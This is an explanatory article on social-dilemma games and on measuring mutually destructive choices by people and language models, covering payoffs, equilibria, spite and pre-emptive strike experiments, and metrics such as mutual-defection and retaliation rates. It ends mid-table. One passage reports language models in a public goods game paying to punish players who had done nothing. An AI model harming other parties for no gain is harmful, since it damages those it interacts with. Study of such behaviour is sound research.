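# Measuring mutually destructive choices by people and language models in games

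## Games in which self-interest can hurt everyone

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players. Each does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse when both are selfish than when both cooperate. Social scientists have used the game since the 1950s to study cooperation between people. In the past few years, researchers have also had language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play it and several related games. The researchers count how often the players hurt each other, and many treat the count as a sign of how cooperative or self-interested the players are.

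In one such game, two players each choose, at the same time and without talking, to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, which game theorists call the "reward" (R). If both defect, each gets 1, the "punishment" (P). If only one defects, the defector gets 5, the "temptation" (T), and the cooperator gets 0, the "sucker's" payoff (S).

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the other player defects, the player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting scores higher in both cases, so the player should defect without needing to guess what the other will do. The other player faces the same payoffs and has the same reason to defect. Each therefore gets 1 point, when each would have had 3 if both had cooperated.

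The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, and in early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Albert Tucker later invented the story about prisoners to explain the idea to psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a better deal for confessing. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

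### Dominance and equilibrium

A player is anyone or anything that makes a choice in the game, such as a person, a government or a program. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player. In theory, it covers everything that player cares about. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoopEval*, a set of cooperation tests for language models, that the games are real dilemmas only if it does. This condition is hard to meet, because someone who would feel awful about cheating a partner doesn't really get 5 from doing it, whatever the experimenter pays out, and so may not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma at all.

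A choice is dominant when it beats every alternative no matter what the other players do. It is weakly dominant when it is never worse and sometimes better. Defection is dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a player needs to know only their own payoffs to see this. Defection can be dominant even when the stakes are unequal. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) describe two prisoners, one of whom serves five extra years in every outcome because of an earlier conviction. That prisoner's best outcome is five years, which is worse than the other's worst outcome of three, but each still does better by defecting.

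Many games have no dominant choice, and for those the usual tool is the Nash equilibrium, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash. It is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In symbols, write u_i for player i's payoff, s_i* for that player's choice and s_−i* for everyone else's. The choices form a Nash equilibrium if

u_i(s_i*, s_−i*) ≥ u_i(s_i, s_−i*)

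for every player i and every alternative s_i. Mutual defection passes this test, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation fails it, because a player who switches alone goes from 3 to 5.

An equilibrium can still give every player less than another outcome would. When both players defect, they get 1 each, whereas they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Of the four possible outcomes, mutual defection is the only one that is worse for both players than another, which makes it the standard example of a mutually destructive outcome. An outcome of 5 and 0 is unfair, but no other outcome is better for both players, because the defector would get less in any of them.

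### Greed, fear and two related games

The opening game gives players two reasons to defect. The first is greed, because a player gets more by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating (T > R). The second is fear, because a player who cooperates with a defector gets nothing, which is worse than the payoff when both defect (P > S). Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, measures greed as T − R and fear as P − S, which are 2 and 1 here. Changing a single payoff can remove either reason and produce a different game.

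Lowering T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, from 5 to 2 removes the incentive to exploit a cooperator and turns the game into the Stag Hunt. A player who expects cooperation now does best to cooperate, for 3 points instead of 2, while a player who expects defection still does best to defect, for 1 point instead of 0. In the story behind the game, which comes from a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and which one the hunters reach depends on how much they trust each other. A hunter can therefore spoil the best outcome out of distrust, without being greedy. If the other hunter cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p points on average and defecting earns 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so cooperating is better only when p is above one half.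 Other payoffs can require more trust. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a shared stag is worth 4 and a hare 3, so p has to be above three quarters.

If T returns to 5 and P falls from 1 to −1, the game becomes Chicken, which biologists call Hawk-Dove. Mutual defection is now the worst outcome for both players. Fear is no longer a reason to defect, since a player who expects the other to defect gets 0 by cooperating and −1 by defecting. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) identifies swerving with cooperating and going straight with defecting. Neither choice is dominant, because each driver wants to go straight if the other swerves and to swerve if the other goes straight. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one driver swerves.

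Perfectly self-interested drivers can still crash, because neither knows who is supposed to swerve. In a further equilibrium, both choose at random. If the other driver swerves with probability p, swerving brings 3p on average and going straight brings 5p − (1 − p). These are equal when p is one third. If both drivers swerve a third of the time, neither can gain by changing, and they crash in four races out of nine.

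| Game | Order of payoffs | Example (T, R, P, S) | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Equilibria without random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | present (2) | present (1) | both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 5, 3, −1, 0 | present (2) | absent (−1) | one defects, the other cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S (T and P may swap) | 2, 3, 1, 0 | absent (−1) | present (1) | both cooperate; both defect |

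Researchers call all three games "social dilemmas". Demir and colleagues list the conditions: R is greater than both P and S, at least one of greed and fear is present, and 2R is greater than T + S. The last condition rules out games in which the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. In the opening game, taking turns would bring each player an average of 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation.

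The difference in motives matters when inferring a player's character from their choices. A player may defect out of greed but not caution in Chicken, and out of caution but not greed in the Stag Hunt. Either motive could explain defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a single defection there is not enough to distinguish them.

### More rounds and more players

In a one-shot game, the players play once, so neither can respond to what the other did. In a repeated game, they play several rounds and see the earlier results, so a player can answer defection with defection and cooperation with cooperation. How much difference this makes depends on whether they know when the game will end. Suppose both players know they will play exactly ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The tenth round is effectively a one-shot game, so both should defect in it. Since nothing they do in the ninth round can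 change that, both should defect in the ninth as well, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this argument backward induction.

Backward induction needs a known last round to start from. Suppose instead that each round is followed by another with probability δ, and that both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good. If they keep cooperating, each can expect 3/(1 − δ) points in total. A player who defects gets 5 in that round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is one half or more, which means the game has an expected length of at least two rounds. Nash described this strategy, now known as "grim", in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. Repetition makes cooperation possible among selfish players but does not guarantee it, because both players always defecting is still an equilibrium.

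The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of n players has some money and can keep it or put it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor greater than 1 but smaller than n and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. Tewolde and colleagues use three players with 1 point each and a factor of 1.5. Someone who contributes gives up 1 point and gets half a point back, whatever the others do, so keeping the point is dominant. Each player ends with 1 point if everyone keeps theirs and 1.5 if everyone contributes. If only one player keeps their point, that player ends with 2 and the other two end with 1 each.

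With two players and the same factor, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which T is 1.75, R is 1.5, P is 1 and S is 0.75. If the factor stays fixed, the temptation not to contribute grows with the size of the group. In a group of ten, a contributor gets back only 0.15 of each point contributed.

### How a language model plays

For decades the players in such experiments were mostly people, often university students. Researchers turned to language models partly because companies began to let models act for people in dealings with strangers and with other models. Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, give this as a reason to study models with behavioural game theory, which examines how players behave in practice. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, add the safety argument that most tests examine one model by itself and so miss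 harm that arises only when several interact. Models are also convenient subjects, because a researcher can wipe a model's memory of the last game and start again. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) uses them to make predictions about games that nobody has yet tried on people.

A language model can only play a game that is described in text. CoopEval uses a typical procedure. The model receives a written description of the game, with an instruction to maximise its own total points, two actions called A0 and A1, and one line for each of the four combinations of actions, showing the points each player would get. In most runs the model writes out some reasoning first. It ends with a percentage for each action, for example 0 for A0 and 100 for A1. A computer program extracts these percentages, randomly picks an action with those probabilities,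 does the same for the other player and calculates the points.

In a repeated game, the program adds each round's result to the text for the next round, since the model has no other record of what happened. Tewolde and colleagues supply the last three rounds in their main experiments, while *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) uses ten, as a rough match for human working memory. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), the number is adjustable, and a sample prompt includes five. In CoopEval, the prompt states that there is an 80% chance of another round each time, but the program always plays fifteen rounds. The researchers then give later rounds less weight in the average, to match the stated odds with less random variation.

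Researchers also choose how to word the game. *Nicer Than Humans* names the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect", labels that reveal which action is cooperative. Neutral labels make it harder for a model to recognise a famous puzzle and recite the textbook answer. Cobben and colleagues hide the game in a story. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same decision, and the payoffs appear only as descriptions of what would follow. Researchers also need a rule for replies that contain no usable choice. Cobben and colleagues count them as failures to choose the best outcome for the group.

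Language models receive no money in these games, even when the prompt describes the payoffs as money. For example, *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) gives earnings in US dollars and describes the choice as a one-time decision, as instructions for a human participant might. Multiplying every payoff by ten would raise the stakes for a person in a laboratory, but for a model it changes some digits in the text. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) draws this contrast with human experiments on stakes. "Self-interest" in these games therefore means that a model plays as though the payoffs mattered to it, often because it is instructed to.

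The other player can be a person, a script with fixed rules or another model. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) use only scripted partners, so that every model faces the same behaviour over twenty rounds. When all the players are models, researchers distinguish self-play, in which copies of one model play each other, from cross-play, in which different models play each other.

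Cobben and colleagues use self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself, for their main results. Self-play requires fewer matchups than cross-play, and each model's score doesn't depend on any other model's choices. Cross-play among their fifteen models would involve 105 different pairs. Tewolde and colleagues do run every combination, which comes to 216 for six models in the three seats of the public goods game. A model that always makes the same choice can never exploit its own copy or be exploited by it, so only cross-play would show how it fares against a different sort of player.

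Self-play also raises an old dispute about whether a player should cooperate with an exact replica. Some philosophers argue that it should, since the replica will do whatever the player does, so they will get either 3 each or 1 each. Others answer that the player's choice does not cause the replica's, so defecting is still better whatever the replica does. The text in CoopEval mentions only "another player", so a model has no reason to consider this question.

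## What counts as a mutually destructive choice

An outcome is mutually destructive when the players could have reached another outcome that every one of them would have preferred. In symbols, let s stand for everyone's choices together. The outcome of s is mutually destructive if some other combination of choices, s′, gives

u_i(s′) > u_i(s)

for every player i. Economists call such an outcome Pareto-dominated, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. The players' motives don't come into it, and neither does the size of the loss. Two players who get 100 points each have a mutually destructive outcome if they could have had 101 each.

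A player chooses an action, but the outcome also depends on what the other players choose. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects rules out 3 points each, but the result can still be 1 point each, or 5 for the defector and 0 for the other player. The second result is exploitation, because the defector gains 2 points compared with mutual cooperation while the cooperator loses 3. A defection in this game is therefore part of a mutually destructive outcome only if the other player also defects.

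In the Stag Hunt, one defection is enough to leave both players worse off than mutual cooperation would. A hunter who leaves to catch a hare gets 2 points and the one still waiting for the stag gets 0, when both could have had 3. This happens because the game doesn't reward greed, meaning that T, the payoff for defecting alone, is below R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. In games where T is above R, a lone defector does better than under mutual cooperation.

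| Outcome | Payoffs | Better for both | Mutually destructive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, one defects | 5, 0 | none | no (exploitation) |
| Chicken, both defect | −1, −1 | 3, 3 | yes |
| Chicken, one defects | 5, 0 | none | no (exploitation) |
| Stag Hunt, both defect | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | yes |
| Stag Hunt, one defects | 2, 0 | 3, 3 | yes |

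### Hard cases

A definition of a mutually destructive choice that required the worst payoff for everyone would leave out the standard example, mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual defection is bad for both players, but a player who cooperates alone does even worse, with a payoff of 0. The same is true in the story about autonomous weapons that Cobben and colleagues give to language models. Two states that both speed up deployment end up worse off than two that both accept limits, but the worst outcome for the minister in the story is to accept limits while the rival secretly speeds up.

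The crash in Chicken would pass even that stricter test. Unlike mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is not an equilibrium, since either driver would have done better by swerving.

Two hunters who both settle for hares also reach a mutually destructive outcome, because each gets 1 point instead of 3. But if each had good reason to doubt the other, neither was selfish or foolish to do so.

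The names of the actions can also mislead. Suppose a researcher describes a race between two companies, labels the actions "safe" and "unsafe", and gives each player 3 points if both are safe and 4 if both are unsafe. Two players who choose "unsafe" do better than two who choose "safe". The public might suffer, but it is not a player and the payoffs don't include its losses, so a researcher who counted the result as mutual defection would be recording a harm that is not in the game.

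Miscoordination is harder to separate from mutually destructive choices because it often meets the definition. Two friends who want to meet but can't phone each other may go to different cafés, so each gets 0 when both could have had 1. Neither friend defected, since neither café favoured one of them at the other's expense. If they could talk, they would agree on a café and have no reason to go anywhere else, whereas each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma would still gain by breaking a promise to cooperate.

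Cobben and colleagues argue that earlier tests of language models concentrated on conflict and neglected miscoordination. Of their 1,535 stories, 180 are games of pure coordination and 141 are versions of the Battle of the Sexes, in which the players want to match but each prefers a different match. On average, their models made the choice that was best for the group 47% of the time in both the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma. However, a model that fails in the Battle of the Sexes may only have guessed wrongly what its partner would do.

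### Harming others for no gain

A spiteful player hurts others without gaining anything, and may pay to do it, whereas a defector hurts others in the course of earning more or protecting themselves. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, a list of traits that could affect how AI systems treat one another, puts spite under "positional preferences", along with wanting to end up better off than others. Economists have built several games to look for spite in people.

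*The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) introduced the joy-of-destruction game. Forty students at Tilburg University earned money by rating magazine advertisements. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings without losing or gaining anything. When partners could see exactly what had happened, students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions. In a second version, chance also destroyed a random amount of up to €1.60, so students usually couldn't tell whether their partner had caused a loss. Students destroyed money in 39.4% of decisions in this version, and the rate showed no sign of falling over the eight rounds.

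Abbink and Sadrieh attribute this to pleasure in being nasty, and conclude that fear of retaliation, rather than kindness, restrained the students whose choices were not hidden. Envy is an unlikely explanation, because students with less work to do, who could expect to be poorer than their partners, were not noticeably more destructive. But some students may have expected their partners to destroy money and retaliated in advance.

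Later results suggest that many people think this way. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009), people played once and paid for any damage they did. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of these experiments, gives the price as a fifth of the damage. When players could blame the damage on chance, 25.8% destroyed money, and 56.3% of those who did expected their partner to do the same. When they could not, 10% destroyed money, and 85.7% of those expected their partner to. Destroying a partner's money offers no protection in this game, so people who do it because they expect the same are taking revenge early rather than defending themselves.

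Whether the result is mutually destructive also depends on the price of destruction. If destruction is free and only one player does it, that player ends up no worse off, so the outcome doesn't meet the definition. If it costs the destroyer something, a single act leaves both players worse off than if neither had acted.

People destroy more of others' money when they think it is undeserved. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) reports the original money-burning experiment, in which players placed bets in groups of four. Two members of each group received extra money because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Each player could then pay between 2 and 25 pence per pound to destroy other players' money. Most players (62.5%) did, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings. Most players destroyed at least as much of the richest other player's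 money as of the next richest player's.

In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo changed the rules so that only the decisions of one player, picked at random afterwards, took effect. The others therefore couldn't harm that player, yet almost half of the players still burned money.

The clearest test of spite gives only one player the power to destroy and removes any inequality that might provoke its use. Jeon and Mago cite four experiments with one-sided destruction. In one, 15.5% of players used the power, in another 11% did, and in the other two almost nobody did. Cost may explain part of the difference, since destruction was free in the experiment with the 11% rate, while players had to pay for it in the two where almost nobody used it. These results suggest that a minority of people will harm a stranger for no gain, and that the size of the minority depends heavily on the experiment's design.

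In *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) found that people destroyed others' money in about 30% of cases across 95 studies with 24,086 participants. They left out games in which destroying money was the most profitable choice. Rates ranged from 14% in social dilemmas with punishment and counter-punishment to 60% in vendetta games, where players take turns paying to steal from each other. In their earlier version, *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior* (2022), the rate was 28% in joy-of-destruction and money-burning games.

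These rates don't cleanly separate unkind people from kind ones. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment with herders in southern Namibia, where 32% paid to reduce another player's income. Of those who did, 16% also gave more than the median player in a public goods game. In another experiment in their review, destruction fell when players had something else to do, which suggests that some of it comes from boredom.

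### Striking first out of fear

In the pre-emptive strike game, destruction does offer protection. Simunovic's *The Preemptive Strike Game* presents it as a test of whether people will attack because they think they need to defend themselves. Two players each have a red button that they can press within a limited time. In the version that Simunovic and two colleagues published in 2013, each player started with 1,500 yen and kept it all if neither pressed. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, cost the other player 1,000 yen and disabled the other's button. A strike left the attacker with 1,400 yen and the other player with 500, so both had less than if neither had pressed.

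A player who cares only about money may still have a reason to press. Suppose the other player will press with probability q, and that each is equally likely to be faster if both try. Waiting earns 1,500 − 1,000q yen on average. Pressing earns 1,400 yen if the other player waits and an average of 950 if both try to press, so its overall average is 1,400 − 450q. Pressing is therefore better when q is above 2/11, or about 18%. The payoffs are ordered as in a Stag Hunt. A player may press out of fear that the other will, but not out of greed, because pressing when the other waits loses 100 yen.

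*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) recounts that almost half of the players pressed, so the fear was justified, because pressing paid better than waiting against opponents like these. When only one player had a working button, 1 person in 26 pressed it. The paper also reports a new run with 176 Japanese students, who started with 1,000 yen and stood to lose 500. By the same arithmetic, pressing now made sense only if q was above one third. In this run 19.3% pressed, so waiting was the better bet. The lower rate fits the weaker reason for fear, although the two groups of students may have differed in other ways.

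Fear produces even more destruction when there is more to lose. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) let players build up earnings over many rounds and "deactivate" the other player at any point. A deactivated player lost all earnings so far and most future income, and could no longer strike back. According to Jeon and Mago, the destruction rate was 77.8% when both players had this power and zero when only one did. Pairs who did not strike in the first round were much less likely to strike later.

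Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added weapons. Each round, players could buy a "rocket", which was called a token in the instructions. A player with more rockets could safely deactivate the other, but if they had equal numbers, a strike by either player deactivated both. When players could see each other's rockets, a player struck in 13 of 29 pairs, and it was always the one with more rockets. When they couldn't, a player struck in only 3 of 29 pairs. In all three, the players turned out to have equal numbers, so the strike deactivated both. One of the players who struck later said it had been a mistake. One person's choice can therefore be disastrous for both sides, even if that person did not mean to make it.

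The strike games are weaker evidence of spite than the joy-of-destruction games because the attacker gives up a little money to avoid losing a lot. But they show that people who want nothing from each other can still destroy each other's earnings.

### Versions with language models

Nobody appears to have published a study of language models playing a joy-of-destruction or money-burning game. The closest experiments involve punishment. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model gives 50 points to a partner and is told that the partner gave nothing back. The model can then give up 6 points to take 30 away from the partner. A model that does so is retaliating, so its choice is not evidence of spite.

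*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) comes closer. Models played a public goods game in groups of four and could pay to punish each other after each round. They punished the wrong players, and not in retaliation. The models with the strongest tendency to do this did it in the first round, before anyone had been punished. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens out of twenty, but lowered the models' by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. This could be harm without cause, but a model that misunderstood what punishment was for might behave the same way.

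In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), human players can pay to destroy the bonus of someone who used a language model to do a task. Each token they pay destroys five of that person's tokens.

### Two meanings of "conflict"

Writers on these games use "conflict" both for a clash of interests and for a damaging event such as a strike, a feud or a war. Baumann means a clash of interests when he describes a social dilemma as a conflict between individual interests and the common good, but a damaging event when he warns that conflicts between AI systems could escalate. Cobben and colleagues call one of their games "No Conflict" because the players want the same thing, but elsewhere they list conflict alongside coordination failure as a danger. Abbink and colleagues use the word for the strike itself when they report their results.

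In the rocket experiment, strikes were more common when the players' financial interests did not clash. Nobody earned anything by striking, so the players had no financial conflict at first. Yet when one player in each pair began with half a rocket more than the other, strikes occurred in 21 of 30 pairs. Abbink and colleagues then kept the head start but put the players' financial interests in conflict by giving each pair 7 Australian dollars to divide in every round. Strikes fell to 7 of 26 pairs. A strike would have ended the bargaining for good, and the players split the money equally in nearly nine out of ten rounds.

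## Counting mutual defection

Once researchers have decided which outcomes are mutually destructive, they can count the choices or the outcomes. The defection rate, d, is the number of defections divided by the number of choices. The mutual-defection rate, m, is the number of games in which every player defected divided by the number of games. If two players play 100 games and each defects in 40, d is 40%, but m can be anything from 0% to 40%, depending on how often they defect in the same game.

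To see how the two rates are related, let X be 1 if one player defects in a game and 0 if not, and let Y be the same for the other player. Both have an average of d, and mutual defection occurs when XY is 1. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Here the covariance is ρd(1 − d), where ρ is the correlation between the two players' choices, so

m = d² + ρd(1 − d)

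If d is 0.4 and the players choose independently, ρ is 0 and they both defect in 16% of games. If they always make the same choice, ρ is 1 and the rate is 0.16 + 0.24, or 40%.

| Correlation (d = 0.4) | Both defect | One defects | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 (always match) | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| ρ = 0 (independent) | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| ρ = −2/3 (never both defect) | 0% | 80% | 20% |

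If the overall defection rate d is fixed, each percentage point added to mutual defection also adds a point to mutual cooperation and removes two points from exploitation. A high mutual-defection rate can therefore mean that the players defect often or only that they tend to make the same choice.

The rule for unreadable replies also affects both rates. In a case study in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), two copies of a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the program records a defection whenever a model twice fails to give a readable answer. If a model defects in 10% of its readable replies and 5% of its replies are unreadable, its recorded defection rate rises to 14.5%. The other player also sees the false defection and may respond with a real one. Cobben and colleagues never count an unreadable reply towards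 mutual cooperation or mutual defection, which lowers their figures for both.

### Why copies of one model tend to match

Two copies of a model can't see each other's choices in a one-shot game. Their choices still correlate if they receive the same text and the model usually gives the same answer to the same text. Suppose the model defects with probability q on a particular prompt. Two copies that answer it separately both defect with probability q². Over a set of prompts, d is the average of q and m is the average of q², which gives

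m = d² + Var(q)

where Var(q) is the variance of q across the prompts. Suppose a researcher uses ten stories. A model that defects with probability 0.4 in every story has no variance, so it defects together with its copy 16% of the time. A model that always defects in four of the stories and never in the other six has a variance of 0.24, and its mutual-defection rate is 40%. Self-play by a nearly deterministic model comes close to this case. Its mutual-defection rate is then almost the same number as its defection rate and adds no information about how it treats a partner.

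Many models are nearly deterministic in this sense. *Do Language Models Mix?* reports how often two replies by one model to the same prompt agree. The game was matching pennies, in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match. Equilibrium play would produce agreement half the time. When the models reasoned first, five of the six had at least 90% agreement in the matching role in every version of the game. The sixth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, fell to 57% in one version. Agreement varied much more in the other role, from 50% to 100%.

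A model can choose each action about half the time without choosing at random. In one version of the game, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies in the matching role. Half the prompts listed one action first and half listed the other, so each action got 50% of the choices. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies that did this would choose the same action if their prompts listed the actions in the same order and different actions if the orders were opposite. If the researcher shuffled the order separately for each copy, the copies' choices would be uncorrelated, although the defection rate would still be 50%.

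Cobben and colleagues' results show how averaging over models can also create a correlation. In their Prisoner's Dilemma stories, both copies cooperated in 47% of games and both defected in 32%. Some of the remaining games contained unreadable replies, but if one copy defected in each of them, the defection rate d was a little over 42%, and independent choices would have led to mutual defection in only 18% of games. But Grok 4.1 Fast and its copy both defected in 91% of the stories, while Claude 4.5 Opus and its copy did so in 1%. Squaring each model's own defection rate and then averaging gives about 27%. So roughly two thirds of the gap between 18% and 32% comes from differences between models, and the rest from models that defect in some stories and cooperate in others.

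Pairing different models removes much of this correlation. No story identifies the other player as a particular model, so Cobben and colleagues could calculate cross-play results by pairing answers they already had. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell by 13 points on average. Since the individual choices had not changed, mutual defection must have fallen by about as much, and exploitation must have risen by about 26 points.

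Players' earlier answers can't be used to predict how they will play against different opponents when the players can respond to each other. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes larger models that always cooperated with their own copies. When any of them played a small 8-billion-parameter model, the pair ended up in mutual defection, because the small model defected and the larger one defected in response.

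### How often rational players would crash

Whether a mutual-defection rate is high depends on the rate expected in that game. Players who care only about their own payoffs would both defect in every one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so 32% is far below the expected 100%. In Chicken, the expected rate depends on the payoffs.

In a game of Chicken with T = 3, R = 2, S = 1 and P = 0, a driver whose opponent goes straight with probability d earns an average of 2(1 − d) + d = 2 − d by swerving and 3(1 − d) by going straight. These are equal when d is one half. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver independently goes straight with probability one half, so they crash in one game out of four.

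Now make the crash much worse by setting P to −10. Going straight earns 3(1 − d) − 10d, or 3 − 13d, which equals 2 − d when d is 1/12. The drivers now crash in only one game out of 144. For any game of Chicken, the equilibrium defection rate is

d* = (T − R) / [(T − R) + (S − P)]

and the crash rate is its square. Biologists often write the game in terms of the value V of a prize and the cost C of a fight, where C is larger than V. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) gives the equilibrium share of Hawks, the players who fight, as V/C. Two Hawks then meet in (V/C)² of encounters, so doubling the cost of a fight cuts the number of fights to a quarter.

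A crash rate of 10% would therefore be low in the game with P = 0 and very high in the game with P = −10. Six of Cobben and colleagues' models crashed in 6% of Chicken stories. If the copies chose independently, each went straight about a quarter of the time, which is the equilibrium rate when S − P is three times T − R. But the payoffs vary between stories, so we can't tell from the overall crash rate whether the models were more reckless than equilibrium players.

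Even a high crash rate can come from sensible choices. When Cobben and colleagues told each copy of the model that the other had signed a binding contract to swerve, crashes rose from 6% to 38%. When each copy instead received a message saying only that the other intended to swerve, crashes rose to 26%. Going straight is the best reply to a driver who will swerve, and each copy had reason to believe that the other would.

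The mixed equilibrium is a suitable benchmark when nothing distinguishes the players from each other, but it is not the only one. The crash rate is zero in the two equilibria without random choice, though to reach one of them the players need some way to settle who yields, such as a traffic light. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011), people played a Hawk-Dove game continuously for two minutes at a time. When all the players belonged to one population, their play came close to the mixed equilibrium. When the same people formed two populations that played against each other, they moved towards an equilibrium in which one side yields.

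That description fits two copies of a model with identical prompts, but the mixed equilibrium requires them to randomise. *Do Language Models Mix?* instructed Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to choose between two actions with stated probabilities. Both models always picked the likelier action when the probabilities were unequal. Two copies that behaved this way in Chicken would never crash if the equilibrium probability of going straight were 1/12. If it were 2/3, they would crash every time, compared with an equilibrium crash rate of 4/9. With a random-number tool, all six models in the study came within about three percentage points of the stated probabilities on average.

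### Measures for repeated play

In a repeated game, researchers can also measure how players respond to each other. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) defines the retaliation rate as the probability that a player defects after the other player has defected, and the forgiveness rate as the probability that the player cooperates instead. Suppose Ann and Bob play the following ten rounds, where C means cooperate and D means defect.

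| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | C | C | C | D | D | D | C | C | C | D |
| Bob | C | C | D | C | D | D | D | C | C | D |

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defection rate | defections ÷ choices | 9/20 = 45% |
| Mutual-defection rate | rounds in which both defect ÷ rounds | 3/10 = 30% |
| Retaliation rate | defections right after the other's defection ÷ the other's defections before the last round | Ann 2/4 = 50%; Bob 3/3 = 100% |
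| Forgiveness rate | cooperation right after the other's defection ÷ the other's defections before the last round | Ann 2/4 = 50%; Bob 0/3 = 0% |
| Persistence of mutual defection | mutual defections followed by another ÷ mutual defections before the last round | 1/2 = 50% |
| Time to first mutual defection | first round in which both defect | round 5 |

Defections in the last round don't count towards the measures of response, because no round follows them. The retaliation and forgiveness rates always add up to 100%, so reporting both gives no more information than reporting one.

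A retaliation rate is hard to interpret without the same player's defection rate after cooperation, because a player who always defects has a retaliation rate of 100% without retaliating. GPT-5 Nano came close to this in Affonso's games, defecting 99% of the time after a defection and 98% of the time after cooperation. Ann defected in two of the five rounds that followed Bob's cooperation, or 40%, which is almost as often as she defected after his defections. Bob defected in only two of the six rounds that followed Ann's cooperation, so his choices depended much more on hers.

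A pair who never defect have no retaliation rate, because there are no defections to divide by. If a researcher pools rounds from many games, the most hostile games supply most of the cases. It therefore helps to report first-round choices separately, as *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) does. Each match then counts equally, and no choice can be a response to an earlier one in the same match.

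The average time to the first mutual defection can also mislead, because it leaves out games in which mutual defection never happens. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran games that ended when either player attacked. Among the games with an attack, the average number of peaceful periods before it was 0.02 when the models did not know how long the game would last, and 1.7 when they knew it would last ten periods. These averages leave out 28 of the 80 games with an unknown end, which stayed peaceful throughout, and so make it look as if a known end delayed attacks. Every game with a known end had an attack, and 60 of those 80 games had ended after one period, compared with 51 of the 80 with an unknown end. The share of games still peaceful after each period is a better measure, because it includes games without an attack.

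### Groups

If each of n players defects independently with probability d, all of them defect with probability dⁿ. When d is 0.4, this is 16% for pairs, 2.6% for groups of four and about 0.01% for groups of ten. A researcher who counted only groups in which everyone defects would find almost none among large groups, even if their members were as likely to defect as players in pairs.

Another measure is the share of groups that miss a target. Suppose a group succeeds only if at least k of its n members contribute. It fails when more than n − k defect, and with independent choices the probability of this is

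Σ C(n, j) dʲ(1 − d)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = n − k + 1 to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j defectors from n players. The two measures can rank the same groups in opposite orders. In this invented example, each of ten groups has four members and needs three contributors.

| Ten groups of four | Defection rate | All four defect | Target missed |
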